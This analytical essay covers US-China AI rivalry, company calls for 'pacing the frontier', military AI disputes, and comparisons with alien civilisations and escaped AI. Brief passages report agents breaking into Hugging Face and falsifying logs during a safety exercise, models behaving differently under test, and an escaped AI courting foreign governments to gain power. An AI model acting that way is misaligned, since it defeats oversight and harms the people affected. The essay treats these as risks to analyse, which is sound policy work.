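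A government that wants to preserve its lead over a rival may also have to restrict AI models that its own companies want to sell, because a model on public sale is available to the rival too. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

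### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Public statements by Chinese officials and advisers partly support the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. During a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said the competition should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, has proposed restricting systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals, and a superintelligence might well do both.

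But Gao made that proposal while rejecting American calls for a general slowdown. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the same forum that evidence and the market should set the pace, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) illustrates how fierce the competition is by quoting China's latest five-year plan, which calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science ...".

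The size of China's data centres does not show whether it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. China might be building at this scale because it is not trying to reach superintelligence first, or because it is trying but cannot get the chips.

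China's response to the H200 offer is more informative. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips because China was trying to build its own, and that China was probably many years behind. A government preparing for a long contest might accept slower progress now to become independent of American suppliers, whereas one that expected the contest to end next year would want every chip it could get. But Bessent was defending his own government's chip policy, and China still wants the United States to relax its restrictions on more advanced chips.

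The public evidence points more to a determined effort to catch up than to a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. It doesn't rule out a secret project, but that project would have to compete for the same scarce chips.

### Companies that say they would rather slow down

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both said they would prefer a pause if everyone paused. A player in a coordination game would have the same preference. But this was easy to say, because nobody was offering them such a pause.

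In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a statement in November calling Anthropic unsafe, cited this decision. The statement itself accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic's decision is consistent with what Amodei said in January, because stopping alone achieves little if rivals carry on, but it is equally consistent with simply wanting to grow.

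In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

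Qian quotes Amodei's condition that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

Both companies have since reported slowing some of their work. Xataka reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship system. The delay, from November to January, will last at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related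 work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of it if Chinese companies kept their pace. That is well within his own limit, so the delay does not show what Anthropic would do if making a model safe took longer than the lead allowed. Anthropic gives up more ground to OpenAI and Google, which compete with it much more closely than any Chinese company does. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had already raised $81.3 billion by then, but it also had new shareholders to answer to.

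A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

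Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training could presumably make a model much better at useful work without making it much better at predicting text.

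Two direct competitors were comparing capabilities in public within a week. This is a small step towards the openness that makes pacing easier to sustain in formal models. But the companies have not agreed on what to measure, and each would still report its own results.

### What a slower leader would lose

Amodei's condition assumes that Chinese companies would continue at roughly their present speed if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, comparing Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip or spies.

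ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the leader and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way. On these estimates, following saves China about seven months.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how American companies carry it out. If they kept developing models at the same pace but released them six months later, after more safety tests, Chinese companies would wait longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. Limiting American companies' computing power would reduce their lead, but perhaps by less than the size of the cut suggests. If each step up in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that halved its computing power would fall back by only about a third of a step.

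ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. This conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies. Delaying a release would also protect the American lead much less if spies could steal the unreleased model. But if the estimate is roughly right, a faster American race also speeds up Chinese progress, and a country in China's position could reach superintelligence a few months after the leader without having made it a national goal.

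### Who decides how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns the pressure to use a technology. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

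In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

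Competition with China could help explain the government's position. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. An American commander who expects to face such an army has a reason to resist limits on automation. Five days after the appeals ruling, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

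But a government might object to a supplier's conditions even if it had no rival. Armies do not usually let manufacturers decide how they use weapons, and a company that can change its product after delivery might create a weakness in wartime. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a company may suffer if it withholds a capability from its own government, but much weaker evidence that rivalry with China is the reason.

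### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their summits in 2026. Each government wants the best AI models but fears the security threats that such models could create, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes.

In September Trump and Xi established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both the dialogue and the channel but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

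The results of the Shenzhen meeting in November are less clear. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. In the Chinese account, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account includes no specific rule for military decisions.

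| Date | Commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written White House account of a meeting between Xi and President Biden | A formal agreement |
| **September 2026** | Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Published statements from both sides | A definition of an incident and rules for reporting one |
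| **November 2026** | Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview | A written text and a definition of "major" |
| **November 2026** | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | Any detail |

None of these commitments provides for verification or enforcement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Both countries could honour it and still build weapons that choose their own targets, because a single drone strike might not count as a major military action.

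Lonergan argues that the September arrangements are better understood as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation, but do not limit what either side can build. Bessent's stated aim for the channel was similarly modest, to make the two leading AI powers more transparent to each other.

Recent accidents have given both governments a practical reason to want the channel. VOA relays reports that almost 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. If American agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an attack.

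Each government would have to learn of the accident before the channel could help. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The two governments would also have to send the right people to talks. When they held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

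Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than these limited results. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has also ruled out "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent insists that the agreement on military decisions does not affect the race, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

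### Competitive pressure or a convenient excuse

A company or government may say that a rival leaves it no choice whether or not it believes this. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may believe that such actions would make the United States safer, but they would also help Meta.

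One way to test such a claim is to see whether it changes with the facts. American anxiety about China often does not change with them, and Qian considers this mostly a psychological problem. In Qian's view, fear of losing makes people accept selective evidence, such as China's plans, its resources or one impressive example. If Qian is right, many who cite China are sincere, but a larger American lead would not necessarily make them willing to slow down.

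Another test is whether the pressure to hurry comes from the rival a company names. If Anthropic hurries because it fears losing customers to OpenAI and Google, an American law could relieve the pressure without any agreement with China. Amodei has asked for federal legislation that would require testing and independent audits and let regulators block dangerous models. His request makes his claim to be under pressure more credible, because the law would bind his own company as well as its competitors. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that such rules could mainly protect established companies from new ones.

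Trump has a reason to oppose strict rules that does not depend on China. After the Shenzhen meeting he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports.

Suspicion also makes calls for restraint less convincing abroad. In September Chinese experts said that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down shared the aim of containing China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons to spread this view, but American conduct gives the claim some support, since Amodei's plan for slowing down depends on keeping China as far behind as possible.

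The claim would be easier to test if a company or government said in advance how large a lead it would need before slowing down, and how much it would then slow down. Amodei has come closest by setting an upper limit on the slowdown. He has not said how much of the lead Anthropic would give up for safety, although the company has promised to extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

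## If the rival came from outside: extraterrestrial civilisations and AI itself

Nobody has detected an extraterrestrial civilisation, so all the evidence about how one would behave as a rival is theory or analogy. The analogies are weak because they draw on human history, which is a single case that may not be typical. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), mentions an estimate of how common hostile civilisations are in the galaxy, based on humanity's history of warfare, and a rebuttal that criticised the method. The theory is more useful, because considering such a distant rival shows which conclusions about arms races depend on the rivals being near each other.

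### A rival that is not a neighbour

An outside power is a rival that does not belong to the system of states. It could be an extraterrestrial civilisation or an AI that has escaped its developers' control. Both differ from a rival state in the quantities that matter most in the models:

| | Rival state | Extraterrestrial civilisation | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gap** | Months or years | Probably millions of years, in either direction | Small at first, but could grow quickly |
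| **Detection lag** | Weeks to years | At least a year for each light-year of distance | Short, unless the AI hides |
| **Shared danger** | High, since both live on one planet | Low, unless a disaster can spread between stars | High for all people, but perhaps not for the AI |
| **Repeated dealings** | Constant | One exchange in a lifetime, at best | Constant, until one side can win outright |
| **Ability to retaliate** | Known, and often nuclear | Unknown, and delayed by decades or centuries | Weak at first, later perhaps overwhelming |
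| **Ability to make promises** | Limited, but treaties and inspections help | Almost none | Uncertain, since nobody can yet read its goals reliably |

The capability gap matters most for a race. Suppose civilisations develop advanced technology at dates spread evenly over a billion years. A close competitor's date would have to fall within a century before or after ours, which is a 200-year window. The chance that any one civilisation falls in that window is 2 in 10 million.

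More civilisations in the galaxy would only slightly raise the odds that one started around the same time as ours. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, treats a million as a highly optimistic figure. Even with that many, there would be less than a one in five chance that any had started within a century of ours. If they were evenly spread, one that had would almost certainly be more than 10,000 light-years away.

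An extraterrestrial civilisation ahead of humanity has probably had any decisive technology for a very long time, and one behind humanity will not get it soon. Neither case gives a government on Earth a reason to finish its AI a year earlier.

The gap could be small if one side copied the other, for example by decoding its transmissions or capturing a probe, or if both belonged to the same species. Korhonen's argument also covers colonies, because a settlement in another star system would probably make its own decisions about war. The most likely interstellar rival of similar ability may therefore be a future human colony.

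Distance would make restraint hard to reward. If humanity gave up a dangerous technology today, a civilisation 50 light-years away would learn of it in 2076 at the earliest, and its answer would reach Earth in 2126. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, it became an equilibrium to race until disaster once news took more than 15 years on average to arrive. Even 50 light-years is optimistic, because with a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy, the chance that any lives that close is only about 1 in 15.

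However, Fudenberg and Koh's model concerns a disaster that ruins both sides. An engineered plague or a nuclear war on a distant planet would not harm the Earth. If a disaster harms only the civilisation that causes it, each civilisation has good reason to be careful whatever the other does. An AI that spread from star to star would be an exception, but hurrying to build its own AI would not let humanity prevent another civilisation from building one.

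### Strike, hide or ignore

The best-known argument for striking first comes from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest full of hidden, armed hunters. Mind Matters (2021) reproduces a summary of the argument's two main assumptions, "chains of suspicion" and "technological explosion". Under the first, a civilisation cannot be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it is peaceful. Under the second, it cannot rely on being stronger, because a primitive neighbour may overtake it quickly by cosmic standards. Its safest course is therefore to destroy any neighbour it finds, and to stay silent so that nobody finds it. The argument combines the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with the commitment problem.

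*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) bases the argument on a view from the philosophy of language, that words get their meaning from how people use them in a context. An explorer can learn an unknown language by pointing at things and watching what people do, but two civilisations that only exchange signals cannot do this, so they have no way to reassure each other. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) lends this some support. It reports a consensus that the message astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974 is too obscure even for other humans to understand.

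Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that two civilisations that do not communicate may fall into a "Hobbesian trap", in which fear leads both to attack although neither wants a war. Suppose that peace is worth 100 to each side, striking a neighbour that holds back is worth 90, a war in which both strike is worth 20, and holding back while the other strikes is worth nothing. Although peace is best for both, a civilisation that thinks its neighbour is equally likely to strike or hold back can expect 55 from striking and only 50 from holding back. Holding back is the better choice only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its neighbour will do the same. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that spreading even the location of another civilisation would be dangerous, since anyone who knew it could make contact.

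Jebari later gave a more hopeful answer with Asker in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024). They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. If so many can exist close together, something may be keeping them from attacking each other. Two civilisations that both reasoned this way would expect peace and avoid the trap. The weak point is that nobody knows what would restrain them. The neighbours might have survived only by hiding, as the dark forest argument predicts.

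Unseen civilisations also undermine the case for striking more generally. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the problem and found that ten assume a known set of players. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation knows that a neighbour it has found will keep attacking. Over three time steps, it can expect to survive 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking looks clearly better. But a third party might punish it for striking, or might have been about to destroy the aggressor anyway.

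Dam proves that striking is certain to remain the better bet, whatever a third party might do, only if the chance of one intervening is at most 44.5%. Over 200 further steps the limit falls to 3.9%, because an unseen party has more time to help or harm. This means that facts about the neighbour alone cannot justify a first strike. It does not prove that peace is safer, because a third party might equally attack those who hold back, so every other course also has a limit below 50%.

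Korhonen makes a more direct case for restraint, based on deterrence. To escape punishment, an attacker would have to identify every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and be lucky enough that no third civilisation responded. If these four conditions are independent and the attacker is 95% sure of each, it still has an 18.5% chance of being punished. At 90%, the chance is 34%. To reduce it to 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

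A one-tonne spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light would strike with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half that of all the world's nuclear weapons by the estimate Korhonen uses. But the attacker would be acting on very old information. A civilisation 200 light-years away that looked at the Earth today would see it as it was in the 1820s, and a fleet it sent at nearly the speed of light would arrive in the 2220s. The rapid progress that makes a strike seem urgent in Liu's novel therefore also makes it dangerous, because the victim may have spread through its solar system by the time the fleet arrives.

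The attacker would have to worry about survivors for a very long time. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people growing at 1% a year could reach seven billion in a little over 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still short for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

This reasoning applies only to civilisations that humanity could eventually hurt. One millions of years ahead might be invulnerable, but Korhonen points out that it would then gain no security by destroying the Earth. It would also have little need for the Earth's resources, since a civilisation able to live in space could get them more easily from asteroids.

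An indifferent civilisation could still be dangerous. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an alien civilisation would seek survival and resources whatever its final goals, so it might harm humanity without meaning to. Baum (2010) suggests in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* that its values could matter as much as its strength, and nobody can predict those values. Korhonen admits that some civilisations might regard destroying "inferior" species as a sacred duty.

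A government that wanted to give up a decisive AI might worry about leaving the Earth defenceless. Korhonen's argument eases that worry somewhat, because it depends more on a potential attacker's uncertainty than on any particular weapon. An attacker could not tell from a distance whether humanity had really given up the technology or its apparent weakness was a trap. Building a visible means of retaliation might be worse. A fast interstellar probe is also a weapon, so another civilisation could mistake a scientific mission for an attack.

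### Who would own the signal

An extraterrestrial civilisation could worsen rivalry on Earth even if it had no interest in humanity. Ken Wisian, a retired US Air Force general, and John Traphagan set out this danger in 2020, and Wisian summarises their argument in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020). A signal might contain advanced science or open a dialogue in which the other side shared technology, and great powers would then compete for sole access.

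Wisian thinks a monopoly on contact might look achievable, because communicating over interstellar distances takes large, specialised facilities. He supposes for the sake of argument that the world has a dozen. The United States and its allies attacked many more sites than that in the wars against Iraq. A superpower might therefore try to keep its own telescopes and disable everyone else's, which could start a war fought purely for knowledge. Wisian proposes putting observatories under international control and adopting binding treaties on first contact.

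Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would be very hard to keep. Research telescopes are expensive because they can search many frequencies and most of the sky. Once astronomers know a signal's source and frequency, a much simpler dish can receive it, and such a dish costs tens of thousands to a few million dollars. Many dishes that now communicate with satellites could also receive it. Conversation would be slow, which would give rivals plenty of time to build their own equipment. The nearest star is four light-years away, so a reply would take at least eight years, and most of the stars that SETI researchers study are at least 200 light-years away.

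The knowledge might also be useless. Wright and colleagues imagine giving medieval scholars a textbook on nuclear weapons, which they could not use without modern physics and engineering. If a country was advanced enough to apply an alien discovery quickly, other countries would probably be close behind. A country that did build an alien weapon would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Wright and colleagues allow for exceptions in fields where humanity may already know enough to use a hint, such as fusion and advanced AI.

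The arguments are convincing about receiving a signal but less so about understanding one. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) distinguishes a beacon, which shows only that somebody is there, from a signal rich in information. If the signal is rich in information, the scarce resource might be the ability to decode it. In a recent exercise called A Sign in Space, thousands of volunteers worked on a simulated alien message. They extracted the signal within days, but decoding the image it contained took another year.

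Decoding a real message would rely heavily on AI, and Garrett points out that large companies now have the necessary computing power and, in some cases, their own receivers. The main SETI declaration of principles, updated in 2026, asks researchers to publish their data and methods but does not oblige a company to disclose anything. The leading AI developers would therefore start with an advantage even if everyone could hear the signal. Garrett also warns that an AI trained on human material could produce a fluent translation that reflects its training more than the message, so a government might race to exploit a discovery that did not exist.

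No institution looks capable of stopping such a race. Under the declaration, researchers should report a discovery to the UN Secretary-General, but *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) notes that the UN has been largely powerless in other global crises. Wright and colleagues recommend openness and better education for policymakers, because even a false belief that a monopoly was possible could start a conflict. Openness would make hoarding the raw signal pointless, though it would do less to stop a company from keeping its translation secret.

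### Does a common enemy unite rivals?

A hostile outside power might instead bring rival states together. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested a small version of this idea at an American summer camp in 1949. He divided boys into two groups, had them compete until they became hostile, and then had them form a joint team against boys from outside the camp. This reduced the hostility for a while, but Sherif thought that uniting groups against an outsider mainly created a larger conflict. In his more famous experiment at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma in 1954, he gave rival groups problems that neither could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply. The groups became friendlier over several days.

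These experiments are weak evidence about governments. They involved a few dozen boys, and the researchers worked hard to produce both the quarrels and the reconciliations. In another camp in 1953, the boys refused to turn against each other and Sherif abandoned the experiment.

Later research suggests that a common enemy unites people only under certain conditions. In a 1976 review, the political scientist Arthur Stein found that external conflict tends to make a group more cohesive if its members already have something in common, all face the threat, and can act together against it. Even a single country may not meet these conditions. In 2021, Rachel Myrick found little evidence that foreign threats reduce political polarisation in the United States.

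The Second World War shows that a common enemy may do little to restrain competition over a decisive technology. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany, but their alliance did not prevent secrecy and spying over the atomic bomb, and it broke down soon after Germany's defeat.

President Reagan hoped that an alien threat would unite rival powers. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, he asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries would help each other if aliens attacked. Gorbachev later recalled that both men agreed they would. But in a 1987 speech, Gorbachev said that it was too early to worry about such an invasion and that nuclear weapons were a more urgent common danger. That September, Reagan told the UN that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat, and suggested that war was already such a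 threat.

That December, the two countries signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Nobody can show that talk of aliens contributed to the treaty, and such talk did not persuade Reagan to give up his planned missile defence in space, which the Soviets saw as a threat to their deterrent. The exchange shows that both leaders could imagine a common interest, but we cannot infer from it how they would have responded to a real invasion, when each might have wondered whether the other would make a separate deal.

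A common enemy could also strengthen the case for building a dangerous technology. In the RAND model of two countries choosing their pace, halving the gap between first and second place lowered the danger needed to keep both cautious from 12 to 6. An outside threat might halve the gap, giving the countries less reason to fear each other, if it led each to promise to use the technology to protect both. But if having the technology sooner also gave each country protection worth 10, each would gain by accelerating alone unless the danger were above 16.

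Governments could also use an outside threat as an excuse to build weapons. Oxnevad (2021), in *The Truth is Mostly Right Here*, argues that the mere idea of hostile aliens could justify almost unlimited military spending. A government can compare its forces with a human rival's, but nobody knows what would be enough against aliens, and nobody can study their language or history to judge their intentions. A government could also tell its neighbours that the new weapons were not meant for them.

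Oxnevad recommends preparing for a hostile encounter anyway, while accepting that this would worsen the security dilemma on Earth. This advice is hard to follow sensibly, because extra weapons are unlikely to help if the aliens are millions of years ahead, but a neighbouring state would certainly have to take those weapons into account. That state would also have little reason to believe the government's assurances, since a weapon built to destroy a spacecraft could probably destroy a satellite.

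Asteroids are an outside threat that has given a government a reason to keep parts of nuclear weapons. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the dismantling of old nuclear warheads. The agency responsible had listed certain sealed components from one type of warhead as surplus, but was keeping them while senior officials considered whether they might be useful against an asteroid heading for Earth.

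The reason had some basis. A 2007 NASA study had found that nuclear explosions near an asteroid would be 10 to 100 times as effective as the non-nuclear methods it analysed. But there are alternatives for smaller objects detected early. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

The case is modest evidence, because the United States kept parts rather than building new bombs, and it already had thousands of other warheads. It does show how a country can cite an unlikely danger to keep a weapon that no longer has a military purpose. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, so the defence might become a greater danger than the asteroids. An AI kept in reserve against an outside threat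 could likewise be used against other states.

### When the outside power is built on Earth

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity answers with an automatic out-of-office message. Russell thinks the world is being almost as casual about the arrival of superintelligent machines. On this view, the AI that rival states are building is itself an outside power that should worry them.

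An extraterrestrial rival might itself be an AI. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced alien civilisation humanity meets is likely to be an AGI. Garrett cites a suggestion that an alien message might contain software, in effect another civilisation's AI model, which could be both valuable and unpredictable. A government that received such a program could choose not to run it, but any rival with the same recording could still do so.

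Rendall and colleagues describe international politics as anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. An escaped superintelligence might create a hierarchy with itself at the top, in which case it would have won the race.

The period before an AI becomes superintelligent resembles a preventive-war problem in which humanity is the declining power. People might be able to stop a dangerous AI only during this period, and an AI that understood this would expect them to try. Rendall and colleagues note that each side might therefore have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. The AI's promise to behave well after it became stronger would be no more binding than a rising state's.

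Rivalry between states could also help the AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that an escaped system might send copies of its code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race would be most tempted to accept.

For the same reason, no government benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so rival states have an interest in the safety of each other's AI. Rendall and colleagues propose that states share what they learn about aligning AI with human goals, even while they compete. They compare this to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging, but a method for making an AI follow instructions may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead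 does not make the warhead more powerful.

The alien comparison fails in a way that matters for policy, because humanity can decide whether and when to build a superintelligence but cannot postpone an alien fleet. Hurrying might be a sensible defence against an enemy that will arrive on a fixed date, but not against an AI that exists only because people hurried, unless somebody else would have built one anyway.

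People also have far more access to an AI than they would have to an alien. Developers choose its training and test it thousands of times under different conditions. It learns from human writing, so its behaviour is less foreign than that of a species with a separate history. At first it also depends on data centres and electricity that people control. Promises and inspection are therefore more practical than they would be across interstellar space. Access does not guarantee safety, because advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

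The most serious difference is how governments would see the threat. An approaching alien fleet would obviously belong to nobody on Earth. A superintelligence would start in one country's laboratory, and that country's leaders would expect to command it and gain an advantage. Their rivals would see it as that country's weapon, so neither side would see a common enemy that might unite them. China and the United States could agree that an uncontrolled AI would threaten both, but still disagree about whether a particular system was out of control.

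An accident could make the common danger easier to see. If an AI escaped and attacked targets in two rival countries, their governments would have a strong reason to cooperate against it. But each would first have to believe that the other had not ordered the attack.
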